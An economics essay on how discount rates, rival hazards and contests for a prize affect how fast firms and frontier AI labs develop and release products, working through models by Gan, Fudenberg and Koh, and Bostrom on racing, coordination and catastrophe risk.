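If a product would sell steadily for six months before becoming obsolete on a fixed date, a one-month delay costs even a perfectly patient firm about 17 percent of revenue. Discounting at 10 percent a year adds only 0.3 percentage points. When the date is uncertain, obsolescence acts as another hazard and raises the effective discount rate. A successor that appears after six months on average adds 2 a year to that rate, and a one-month delay then costs 16 percent.

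These percentages can exaggerate the pressure, because a product with a short life has a small payoff. Suppose that a product would earn $10 billion a year, the discount rate is 10 percent, and a rival will arrive in a year on average. If the first to launch keeps the market permanently, the payoff is worth $100 billion and a month's delay costs $8.8 billion. If the rival will take over the market on arrival even when the developer has launched first, the payoff is worth only about $9.1 billion and the month costs $0.8 billion. The loss is 8.8 percent in both cases, but in the second the developer gives up only a month of sales, and launching sooner would not secure a permanent position.

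A growing market has the opposite effect if profits depend on the calendar date rather than the time since launch. Suppose a product will be sold until a fixed date five years from now. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the first month contributes 2.1 percent of the present value of profits if they are steady, but only 0.3 percent if they double every year, because most of the money comes near the end. A developer in a fast-growing market therefore loses little by missing the first month, unless early customers stay with their first supplier, in which case the delay also reduces sales in the more profitable years that follow.

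### Where the formula breaks down

A rival's hazard rate seldom stays constant for long. If it varies, the developer has to replace hD with the total hazard that accumulates during the delay, which can't be calculated from the average arrival time alone. For example, a rival might be equally likely to finish at any time in the next two years. Its expected arrival is a year away, as in the earlier example, but a month's delay now costs only 5 percent, because the chance that it finishes in the first month is 1 in 24. If it has not finished after 23 months, it is certain to finish in the next one. With the same discount rate and the same rival, a developer may therefore be right to take its time testing today and to hurry a year from now.

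Bobtcheff and colleagues show that when the rate of rival breakthroughs rises over time, people who make their discoveries later spend less time improving them. News of a rival can also suddenly change how long someone waits. Charles Darwin had been torn for two years between writing a full account of natural selection and publishing a quick summary. After a second parcel from Alfred Russel Wallace reached him in 1858, he decided to publish a sketch of about a dozen pages.

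A lead also matters when research progress accumulates. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), a firm's chance of discovery depends on how long it has been at work. If two firms would both lose money by staying in until the end, even the smallest head start drives the follower out. A pause could therefore lose a developer the race if it gives up the whole lead, but might harm it very little if part of the lead remains.

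Rivals may also respond to the delay. In Doraszelski's 2008 model, if the loser gets little, each firm slows down when the other does, so a developer that slows down would face a lower hazard. If imitation is very profitable, the other firm speeds up instead. Gan finds that when one AI laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow only part of the way. In the two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder still if the follower catches up. A delay long enough for the follower to catch up would raise the hazard for the rest of the race.

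Real competitors do not always fall back when they are behind. The Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998, as Doraszelski (2003) notes in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*. In his model, a firm works harder in response to a rival's progress if it has accumulated a lot of knowledge, and less hard if it has accumulated little. A developer that estimates h from its rivals' past pace could therefore set it too high or too low.

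The formula overstates the cost most when the rivals wait too. Suppose every developer tests for three months after finishing its product. In the first three months of the race nobody can release anything, so the rival hazard is zero, as Hopenhayn and Squintani note for their patent race. After that it returns in full, because a rival that finished three months ago can release today. The shared testing period therefore doesn't protect a developer that adds a fourth month alone. But if all of them add the fourth month, every release moves back by a month and the order of arrival stays the same. Each developer then loses only the 0.8 percent from discounting, instead of 8.8 percent.

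Whether a developer can count on its rivals depends partly on how quickly they see what it does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each decide when to stop advancing a dangerous technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then beyond a certain level of risk either can stop knowing that its rival will follow. If they learn this too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. Their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds that AI companies develop models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer lag between development and release lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and makes breaking a shared slow pace more tempting.

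## How much of AI labs' speed discounting can explain

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models competing AI labs using the discount rate, the rivals and the risk of disaster. In its main scenario, the contest to finish early accounts for about nine tenths of the labs' hurry, and discounting adds little. But Gan assumes that labs discount at only 3 percent a year. At the rates companies report using, his formula gives discounting a much larger share. If the danger is lower than in his main scenario, discounting can account for all of the labs' speed.

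### How speed creates danger in the model

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI system that automates the engineering work of AI research and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among research that makes models more capable, safety research, and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the period lasts 18 months.

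A lab's capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 during the period. Its rate of progress is

rate of progress = f(F) × √(xK)

where K is the lab's compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and f(F) is the productivity of research done with the help of a model of capability F. Compute doubles every six months, and for the same compute the models at the end make research ten times as fast as those at the start. Progress is therefore slow at first. A lab at full speed needs about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only 3 more to finish.

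A lab's speed grows with the square root of its research compute, so it must quadruple that compute to double its speed. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore lengthens the time to finish only from 18 months to 22.1.

Delay can reduce the danger because safety knowledge accumulates over time. With 5 percent of compute going to safety research, a year's work multiplies the hazard of every later model by about 0.36. The disaster hazard at any moment is

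disaster hazard = (hazard of running the current model + hazard of training a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard of training rises with the rate of progress. At full speed, running and training contribute equally to a 75 percent chance of disaster, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

A slower lab has more knowledge at each step but also runs each dangerous model for longer. Gan measures the net effect by the value of a month, V, which is the reduction in cumulative disaster hazard from one more month of delay. If every lab halved its research share from 50 to 25 percent, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 66 percent. Cumulative hazard would fall from 1.39 to 1.08, or by about 0.075 for each of the 4.1 months of delay. At the 50 percent share, V is 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent a month. Extra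 knowledge adds about 10.8 points to V, and longer exposure subtracts about 2.6.

V shrinks as labs slow down, because the first months of delay leave less danger for later months to remove. A lab keeps slowing down until another month of delay is no longer worthwhile.

### The racing hurdle

What a month costs depends on what the labs are competing for. At the end of the period each of N labs owns a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, which stands for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee the prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^k, where k measures how strongly the prize depends on timing. The prize makes up a share p of the industry's total value:

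p = prize / (prize + N × B)

A disaster at any lab destroys everyone's payoff. A lab that finishes at date T therefore values its position at

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + prize × chance of winning)

where H is the industry's cumulative disaster hazard and r is the monthly discount rate.

Suppose all N labs are equally far along and one of them considers taking a month longer. The hazard along its own path falls by V. That lab contributes only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so H falls by V/N, which raises the lab's expected payoff by the same proportion.

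A month's delay reduces the lab's payoff by a proportion r through discounting. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning, which is 1/N when all the labs are level, by about k(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this reduction by the prize and dividing by the lab's expected payoff, B + prize/N, gives a proportional loss of k(N − 1)p/N, where p is the share of the expected payoff that comes from the prize.

The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + k(N − 1)p/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle, the smallest cut in cumulative disaster hazard for which a competing lab will wait another month:

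racing hurdle = Nr + k(N − 1)p

Gan's baseline has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize worth 3B, which makes p one half. He sets k at 0.075, so that a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. If all three labs are level, a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points. That is a loss of 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of its expected payoff of 2B. The racing hurdle is 0.75 plus 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

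If a rule set the same research share for every lab, none would lose ground by waiting, and each would benefit from the others' added safety. The hurdle would then be only r, or 0.25 percent a month, while the racing hurdle is 33 times as high.

Part of the difference arises because one lab's delay protects all three payoffs, while the lab counts only its own third of that benefit. It therefore requires three times the hazard reduction, 0.75 percent instead of 0.25 percent, to offset the same loss from discounting. The contest adds the other 7.5 percentage points.

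The 0.50 points for the uncounted hazard would disappear if r were zero, because there would be no loss from discounting to multiply. The contest's 7.5 points include the same multiplication, since the lab's own loss is only 2.5 percent a month. For a single lab, the contest is therefore equivalent to adding 30 points to its yearly discount rate, for an effective rate of 33 percent. One rival expected in about three years and four months, who would leave the loser nothing, would have the same effect, so by that measure the contest in Gan's baseline is not especially fierce.

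### Racing with and without the contest

With a hurdle of 8.3 percent, the labs put half of their compute into research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of disaster. If a lottery awarded the prize regardless of when each lab finished, they would cut research to 0.33 percent of compute and finish in 55 months, with a 12 percent chance of disaster. If they all adopted the research share that is best for them jointly, they would finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of disaster. Full coordination would therefore lower the chance of disaster by 69 percentage points, and removing the contest alone would lower it by 63.

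The contest looks less important if one removes the uncounted hazard first. If each lab had to count in full the danger its research creates for the others, the hurdle would fall to 2.75 percent, a third of its former level, and the chance of disaster would fall to 33 percent, even with the contest still in place. Ending the contest after that would close only 39 percent of the original gap, compared with 91 percent if the contest ends first. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. Neither the contest nor the uncounted hazard alone could keep the labs racing at half their compute.

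The hurdle also rises with the number of competitors, from 5 percent with two labs to 10.6 percent with four. The share of compute that labs put into research would rise from 11 percent to the upper limit of 95 percent.

Gan describes an arrangement in which discounting would be the only reason for haste. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, they would all work from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead, and each would count all the hazard its research added, so the hurdle would fall to r. Real labs would probably publish with a lag and keep some work private, which would restore some of the competition.

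If one lab alone slowed to the pace best for all three, the other two would cut research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of disaster would fall only to 57 percent.

The results also depend on how dangerous development is, because labs need less of a push to develop quickly when there is less danger to avoid. When Gan fits the model to a 25 percent chance of disaster at full speed, the racing hurdle is only 1.7 percent, and about 1 percentage point of that comes from the contest. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second, an average of 44 percent.

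### What a higher discount rate changes

Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into research and calculates that V is 8.3 percent at that share. He subtracts the 0.75 percentage points that come from discounting and the uncounted hazard, and attributes the remainder to the contest. His estimate of the contest's strength is therefore not based on evidence about AI markets. Because V depends on the technology and its dangers, not on the discount rate, a higher rate reduces the part he attributes to the contest.

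A discount rate of 3 percent is low for a company, since the firms that Gormsen and Huber studied put even their cost of capital at 8.4 percent on average. Gan's appendix varies the prize, the number of labs, the length of the takeoff period and several other inputs, but reports no case with a higher discount rate. The figures below apply his formula to other rates, with V still at 8.3 percent, and do not appear in his paper.

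| Discount rate per year | Discounting | Uncounted hazard | Contest (remainder) | Contest's share of the hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 91% |
| 8.4 percent | 0.70 | 1.40 | 6.2 | 75% |
| 15 percent | 1.25 | 2.50 | 4.5 | 55% |
| 33 percent | 2.75 | 5.50 | 0 | 0% |

*Parts of the racing hurdle in percent a month, for three labs and a 75 percent chance of disaster at full speed.*

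If labs discount at 15 percent a year, discounting and the hazard they don't count together account for about 45 percent of the hurdle, and at a discount rate of about 33 percent they account for all of it. Discounting has this much influence only because labs don't count all the danger they create. A lab that did would have to discount at 99 percent a year to race this fast without a contest.

Another way to judge the importance of discounting is to work out how the race would change if the labs became perfectly patient. The next table does this for labs with initial discount rates of 3 percent and 15 percent. Both cases start with the same race, so the contest is weaker in the 15 percent case, where discounting accounts for more of the labs' speed.

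| | Labs that discount at 3 percent | Labs that discount at 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The race as fitted | 18 months, 75% | 18 months, 75% |
| The race without discounting | 20 months, 70% | 29 months, 49% |
| The race without the contest | 55 months, 12% | 32 months, 43% |
| A common research share | 69 months, 6% | 48 months, 18% |

*Length of the takeoff period and chance of disaster. Three of the results at 3 percent are Gan's. The row without discounting and the 15 percent column are calculations from his formulas, partly by interpolation between his results.*

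Perfect patience would slow the labs by only about two months if they now discount at 3 percent, but by about eleven months if they discount at 15 percent. Even at the higher rate, the contest matters somewhat more than discounting, but removing the contest first would close only about 56 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 91 percent at the lower rate. Coordination also achieves less at the higher rate, because impatient labs would jointly accept more risk to finish sooner.

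If the contest instead stays at Gan's original strength and the discount rate increases to 15 percent, the hurdle would rise to 11.3 percent, and the labs would put the maximum 95 percent of their compute into research. They would finish in 14.6 months with an 81 percent chance of disaster. Extra impatience has a modest effect here because the labs are already close to their top speed.

The choice between these versions depends on how much a lead is worth. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 in the fit at 3 percent and by 1.7 in the fit at 15 percent. In the fit at 33 percent, a lead has no value. That last case is hard to believe, because Amodei counts part of Anthropic's commercial lead among the things the company has given up for safety. Venture capitalists do require a return close to 33 percent, but much of that return covers the chance that a company fails.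 Discounting is therefore unlikely to fully explain a race as dangerous as the one in Gan's baseline.

Discounting could fully explain labs' speed in a less dangerous race. Gan notes that V at the racing share is proportional to the cumulative disaster hazard at full speed. Labs therefore have less reason to wait when the technology is safer, and even a lower discount rate is enough to make them hurry.

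| Chance of disaster at full speed | Value of a month at 50 percent research | Yearly rate that explains the whole hurdle | The same if each lab counted all the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% | 33% | 99% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 17% | 50% |
| 25% | 1.7% | 7% | 21% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 8% |

*Discount rates at which three labs would put half of their compute into research without any contest, calculated from Gan's formula.*

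If the chance of disaster is 25 percent, a discount rate of about 7 percent a year, below the average company's cost of capital, is enough to explain all of the labs' speed. At 15 percent a year, the labs would put more than half of their compute into research even if leads were worthless. The assumed share of compute that goes to research affects the result much less than the chance of disaster does. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 75 percent, discounting and the uncounted hazard would together explain all of the speed at a rate of about 27 percent a year for labs that put 25 percent of their compute into research, and about 36 percent a year for labs that put in 75 percent.

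Forecasters and AI researchers disagree about which level of danger is realistic. Gan takes his lower figure of 25 percent from the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the probability that misaligned AI will take over by 2100. He also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates include futures in which AI is developed slowly or carefully, so the probability for a race at full speed should be higher.

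### What the scenario leaves out

The baseline figures come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for regulating AI development. The group gives the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and a reduced risk of 40 percent under strict regulation "for the sake of example". It says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

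Gan uses the 40 percent figure to work out how productive safety research is, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by that much. Labs would not settle on half of their compute, however strong or weak the contest between them, if the pause left the risk above about 49 percent or if a full-speed takeoff lasted less than about 13 months. Each month with a given model is then so dangerous that moving on quickly avoids a lot of exposure, and labs do better by either slowing almost to a halt or racing as fast as they can.

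Of the model's omissions, revenue before the end of the period matters most for the role of discounting. Labs in the model earn nothing until they finish, so the only downside of research is the danger it adds. Real labs give up sales when they use compute for research. A higher discount rate makes those immediate sales more valuable relative to a distant prize, so it could lead a lab to do less research and finish later. If so, the calculations above overstate how much of the labs' speed impatience explains.

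*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds the value of customer services to the same technology, but for a single regulated lab rather than a race. Gan reports that in one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of spending on compute went to uses other than serving paying customers. Not all of that is capability research, but a company that mainly wanted its money soon would be unlikely to invest so heavily. The lab seems to expect a large payoff later, fear losing it to a rival, or both.

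Each lab in the racing model also chooses one research share for the whole period, so it cannot slow down when the danger rises or respond when a rival slows down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms earn profits throughout and change speed at any moment. If the disaster hazard is high enough, two firms in their model can keep to a slow pace without a binding agreement. Gan's labs would break a non-binding pledge to go slowly, because each would gain by speeding up again. His fixed research shares may therefore make the race look harder to stop than it is.

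Safety effort is also fixed. When Gan raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent at every lab, the racing labs increase capability research to 75 percent of their compute, and the chance of disaster falls only from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4 percent. Foreign competitors could make such a rule harder to maintain, and Gan (2026) studies them separately in *Agreements Have a Clock*. If the labs could delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the best common research share would be 7.7 percent, and the chance of disaster would still be 47 percent.

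All the labs in the model also share one discount rate. The term is simply Nr only because each lab loses the same proportion of its payoff by waiting a month. A lab that can draw on a large parent company's profits may lose quite a different proportion from a start-up that depends on new investors, and the hurdle would then differ between labs.

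## Whether more patient rivals take more care

A developer with a lower discount rate minds a month's delay less, which suggests that patient developers would test for longer. But a lower discount rate also makes a long-lived prize worth more, so a patient developer has more to lose if a rival arrives first. Either effect can be stronger, depending on how much a disaster would harm the developer and whether waiting only postpones the prize or also puts it at risk.

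### A cheaper month but a larger prize

Suppose that the first developer to release a product earns a profit of f a year for ever and that everyone else earns nothing. At a discount rate of r, the prize is worth f/r on the day of release. If the rival hazard is h, waiting erodes this value at the effective discount rate of r + h, so a short delay costs

(r + h) × f/r = f × (1 + h/r)

per unit of time. Without a rival, h is zero and the cost is simply f. A month of waiting then costs a month of profit at any discount rate, because a patient developer loses a smaller fraction of a larger prize and the two differences cancel out.

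When there is a rival, the discount rate's effects on the value of the prize and on the share lost by waiting no longer cancel out, and a patient developer loses more money by waiting than an impatient one, though a slightly smaller share of the prize. If the product earns $1 billion a year and h, the rate at which the rival wins the prize, is 1 a year, a developer with a discount rate of 3 percent values the prize at $33 billion and loses about $2.9 billion, or 8.6 percent, by waiting a month. A developer with a discount rate of 15 percent values it at $6.7 billion and loses about $640 million, or 9.6 percent.

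A delay costs a patient rival more than an impatient one almost entirely because of profits in the distant future. If the product earned nothing after its first five years, a month's delay would cost 0.40 years of profit at a discount rate of 3 percent and 0.34 years at 15 percent. Patience therefore adds most to the pressure to avoid delay when the winner expects lasting dominance, as in Tan's model of the race to artificial general intelligence.

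### What a disaster would cost the developer

When a disaster can destroy only the prize, a larger prize raises the benefit of testing and the loss from waiting in the same proportion. To be worthwhile, a month of testing must then lower the chance of disaster by about 8.6 percentage points at a discount rate of 3 percent and 9.6 points at 15 percent, so the more patient developer is slightly more careful. The same holds in Gan's model of AI labs, where a higher discount rate always raises the racing hurdle.

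The order reverses if a disaster costs the developer a fixed sum, such as a fine, and leaves the prize intact. Suppose the fine equals ten years of profit. The patient developer gives up 2.9 years of profit by waiting a month, so waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least about 29 percentage points. For the impatient developer, a reduction of 6.4 points is enough.

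| What a disaster costs the developer | 3 percent a year | 15 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | 8.6 points | 9.6 points |
| A fixed sum of ten years' profit | 28.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Both | 6.6 points | 3.8 points |

*Reduction in the chance of disaster that justifies a one-month delay, with a rival hazard of 1 a year. The figures assume that testing leaves little risk.*

If a disaster destroys the prize and also costs a fixed sum L, a delay of length D requires a reduction of about

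(r + h)D / (1 + rL/f)

A lower discount rate reduces this requirement only if L is less than f/h, the profit that the product earns in the time the rival is expected to need. If the rival is expected in a year, for example, greater patience strengthens the case for care when the fixed loss is less than one year's profit and weakens it when the loss is larger. If there is no rival, greater patience always strengthens the case for care.

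A fixed fine therefore has less influence on a patient company in a race. If a month of testing lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, the fine that makes the testing worthwhile would have to equal about 6 years of profit for the developer that discounts at 15 percent and about 24 years for the one that discounts at 3 percent.

Many of the things a company could lose are streams of future income, such as the profits from its existing products. If they would last as long as the prize, a lower discount rate raises the value of both in the same proportion. A company that mainly fears for its existing business will then take more care if it is patient, even with a rival close behind.

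### Two firms that can race or hold back

The calculation so far treats the rival hazard as given, but if the rivals are patient too, their patience also affects how fast they move. Fudenberg and Koh study this interaction in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model in which two firms see each other's progress and can change speed at any time.

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's capability stays within the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms face a disaster hazard that may be constant or may rise with the distance above it. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means advancing together at g, the speed of safety knowledge.

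A firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns a profit of

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

at each moment. Its own progress at full speed raises its profit at the rate α, and the rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

The results depend on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safe level worth as much as the race the firms face. The table gives the two cutoffs that divide its possible values, both in general and for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, when they are 0.5 and 1. The model's unit of time is arbitrary. If it is 20 years, racing in this example raises a firm's own profit by 10 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 5 percent.

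| Effective hazard | In the example, per year | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2.5% | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 2.5% to 5% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 5% | Pacing, but not racing |

*Equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the state of safety knowledge.*

The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses less profit growth by slowing down when its rival slows down too. A firm that slows from full speed to g while its rival races loses (1 − g)α in profit growth, or 5 percent a year in the example. If the rival also slows down, it erodes the firm's profit less quickly, so the firm regains (1 − g)β and its net loss is 2.5 percent a year. When the hazard lies between these two figures, each firm prefers to do what the other does.

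The discount rate appears in neither cutoff. Under a constant hazard λ, the effective hazard is also λ, so patience has no effect on which equilibria exist. Per unit of current profit, the values of the two courses for a pair of level firms are

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is the smaller of the two, which happens when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). This condition does not depend on r, because r appears in both denominators and cancels. Both firms earn profits throughout, so slowing down reduces the growth of their profits without postponing a payoff. A constant hazard lowers the value of future profits in the same way as slower growth does.

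Patience still changes how much firms gain by pacing rather than racing. With a constant hazard of 3.5 percent a year, pacing is worth 13 percent more than racing for firms that discount at 10 percent, 8 percent more at 15 percent and less than 3 percent more at 40 percent.

If the hazard rises with the distance above the safe level, patience also affects which equilibria exist. The effective hazard is then an average of the hazards at each stage of a race, weighted by the firm's expected discounted profits at that stage, allowing for the chance that it doesn't survive to earn them. A patient firm gives more weight to the later stages, which are the most dangerous. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, with the same α, β and g, the hazard starts at zero and grows by about 0.8 percentage points each year of racing.

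| Discount rate per year | Effective hazard per year | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5.6% | Pacing, but not racing |
| 15 percent | 4.5% | Both racing and pacing |
| 40 percent | 2.1% | Racing, but not permanent pacing |

*The row for 15 percent is the published example, converted to years. The other two are calculations from the same formula.*

The technology and its dangers are the same in all three rows. The firms that discount at 40 percent race because most of what they value comes in the first few years, before the hazard has grown. This is the clearest case for expecting patient rivals to take more care. It holds only if a disaster would destroy the firms' own profits and the danger grows as the race goes on.

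### What more complicated strategies allow

Firms can also base their decisions on the whole history of the race, which allows rewards and punishments. Below the lower cutoff, this still cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either firm can guarantee itself more by racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove a stronger result for firms that start level at the edge of safety. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, racing side by side for ever is the only outcome when

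r + effective hazard > (α² + β²) / (α − β)

In the example, the right side is 5, or 25 percent a year. The firms that discount at 40 percent easily meet this condition. With an effective hazard of 2 percent, firms would need a discount rate above 23 percent to meet it.

The condition is there because a firm with a long lead can eventually earn very large profits. Two patient firms might together be better off if one pulled ahead while the other held back, so the proof does not rule out such arrangements at low discount rates. These arrangements would not necessarily be safer, since the leader could still be racing.

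Very patient firms can even agree to take turns developing beyond the safe level, which is more dangerous than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium of this kind for a constant hazard between the two cutoffs, and both firms expect to earn more in it than they would by pacing. The discount rate and the hazard must add up to less than α, which is 10 percent a year in the example, so a discount rate of 6 percent and a hazard of 3 percent would qualify. Each firm lets its rival take a turn because it cares enough about the profits from its own turn later on.

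### When the firms can stop for good

The discount rate disappears for a different reason in *Racing to Ruin*. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops developing cannot start again, and that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. So once both firms have stopped, they keep earning profits with no further risk of disaster.

Consider a firm whose rival has already stopped. It should stop too as soon as

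growth in its profit from further development ≤ disaster hazard

If another month of development would raise profit by 1 percent and carry a 1 percent chance of disaster, the firm is indifferent at any discount rate. A patient firm values future profits more, but this increases the expected gain and the expected loss equally. The firm also does not have to wait for its money, because it earns profits whether it continues or stops.

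A similar rule limits how far the firms go while both are still racing, provided that they see each other's decisions at once. Both stop by the point where a firm would not gain by continuing alone while its rival stayed at its current level. The upper limit is therefore the same for two patient firms as for two impatient ones.

The discount rate returns if the danger persists after development ends. Suppose that the technology leaves behind a permanent hazard λ, which rises by a small amount Δλ with each further month of development. A firm that stops then discounts its future profits at r + λ, and Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rule becomes

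monthly growth in profit ≤ Δλ / (r + λ)

If the hazard is already 1 percent a year and another month would permanently add 0.1 percentage points, a firm that discounts at 3 percent continues only if that month raises its profit by more than 2.5 percent. At a discount rate of 15 percent, a gain of just over 0.6 percent is enough. The patient firm stops sooner because it expects to live with the added danger for longer.

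With a background hazard of 10 percent a year, the required gains fall to about 0.8 and 0.4 percent. Both firms continue for longer, and patience makes less difference. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. The future is already so uncertain that even a patient firm loses little from slightly more danger. Patience therefore limits development most while the technology is still fairly safe.

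### How soon a rival responds

Firms that limit their speed without a binding agreement rely on the threat that anyone who speeds up will start a race. The standard way to analyse such threats is a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice in every period.

Suppose that each of two developers earns 3 per period if both hold back. One that rushes while the other holds back earns 5 for one period, after which cooperation breaks down and each earns 1 per period for ever. If a payoff one period away has a discount factor of δ, holding back is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, and rushing is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is therefore at least as good when

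δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

A period is the time the other developer needs to notice the change and respond. If that takes six months, a discount rate of 40 percent a year still gives a discount factor of 0.82. The factor falls to 0.5 only if the response takes about 21 months at that rate, or 4.6 years at 15 percent. With these payoffs, ordinary commercial impatience would not undermine restraint among rivals that can watch each other.

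Restraint is harder to sustain if the race could end before the punishment begins. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance every six months that some outside event ends the contest and all further payoffs. The developers must then multiply their six-month discount factor of 0.82 by the 60 percent chance of continuing, which gives 0.49, just too low to sustain restraint.

A lasting lead is a bigger problem. If a developer that rushes for one period would then earn more than 3 per period, even with its rival racing, it gains by rushing at every discount factor. The more patient it is, the more it values the lead. Patience supports restraint only if the punishment leaves the developer worse off than cooperation would have.

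*Cooperating against Catastrophe* compares the value of pacing with the value of racing instead of testing the discount factor, because its firms respond immediately. As long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, the threat of a permanent race sustains pacing if and only if both firms value pacing at least as much as racing.

When there is a lag between developing a model and releasing it, patience also matters because the race that punishes a hidden burst of speed comes later, and an impatient firm cares less about it. In the example with a constant hazard of 3.5 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 6.4 years at a discount rate of 10 percent, 3.9 years at 15 percent and 1.3 years at 40 percent. These limits are long because events in the example happen slowly. If every rate, including the discount rate, were ten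 times as high, the limits would be a tenth as long.

Slow detection has a similar effect in *Racing to Ruin*. In one example, a racing firm's profit grows by 50 percent a year, a rival's progress reduces it by 25 percent a year, and the disaster hazard during development is 1 a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. At 20 percent, the threshold is 7.5 years. A patient firm will stop first even if its rival is slow to notice, because it values the safe profits that follow once both have stopped.

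Patient firms also need less trust in each other to have a chance of avoiding disaster. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that fear their rival is irrational and will never stop. In the same example, with immediate detection, both firms are certain to race to disaster if each believes the chance that the other is rational is below about 5 percent. At a discount rate of 20 percent, this threshold rises to about 8 percent under Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

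### The best date to launch superintelligence

In Bostrom's model of the launch of superintelligent AI, mortality has much the same effect as a rival, although there are no competing firms. People who wait for the technology may die before it arrives, just as a developer who waits may lose the prize to a competitor.

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, which corresponds to a mortality hazard m₀ of 2.5 percent a year. A successful launch would lower this to m₁, about 0.07 percent, and extend life expectancy to 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone. Safety work reduces the chance of failure by a fixed proportion each year, at a continuous rate c. If life after the launch is longer but no better, the best time to launch is when the chance of failure has fallen to

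(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r + c)

The discount rate r appears only in the denominator, so a higher rate always means waiting for a lower risk. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, people who do not discount should launch once the chance of failure falls to 18.6 percent, while people with a discount rate of 3 percent should wait until it falls to 15.1 percent.

Without discounting, the life expectancy after a successful launch is worth 35 times as much as the 40 years that people already expect. At a 3 percent discount rate, it is worth only 1.8 times as much, which gives people little reason to risk their present lives. Patience makes a successful launch more valuable to them, as it does for a developer racing towards a permanent monopoly, so they are willing to take more risk to achieve it.

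The table compares this case with one in which life after the launch is also twice as good. Impatience can then favour an earlier launch.

| Initial risk and yearly reduction | Longer life, no discounting | Longer life, 3 percent | Twice as good, no discounting | Twice as good, 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | 6 months | At once |
| 50%, falling by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
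| 80%, falling by 1% a year | 14 years | 76 years | 13 years | 27 years |
| 20%, falling by 50% a year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |

*Best time to wait before launching. The figures come from Bostrom, except the column for a life twice as good without discounting, which is a calculation from his formula.*

When safety improves quickly, discounting the benefit of a longer life makes almost no difference, because the risk soon becomes small enough for anyone to accept. Discounting at 3 percent can add decades to the wait if safety improves very slowly, even if life afterwards would be twice as good.

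Bostrom's formula also gives the point at which the effect changes direction. A higher discount rate leads to an earlier launch if life afterwards is better than life now by a factor of more than

1 + (m₀ − m₁) / c

If risk falls by 10 percent a year, life would have to become only 1.23 times as good for impatience to become a reason for haste, compared with 3.4 times as good if risk falls by 1 percent a year.

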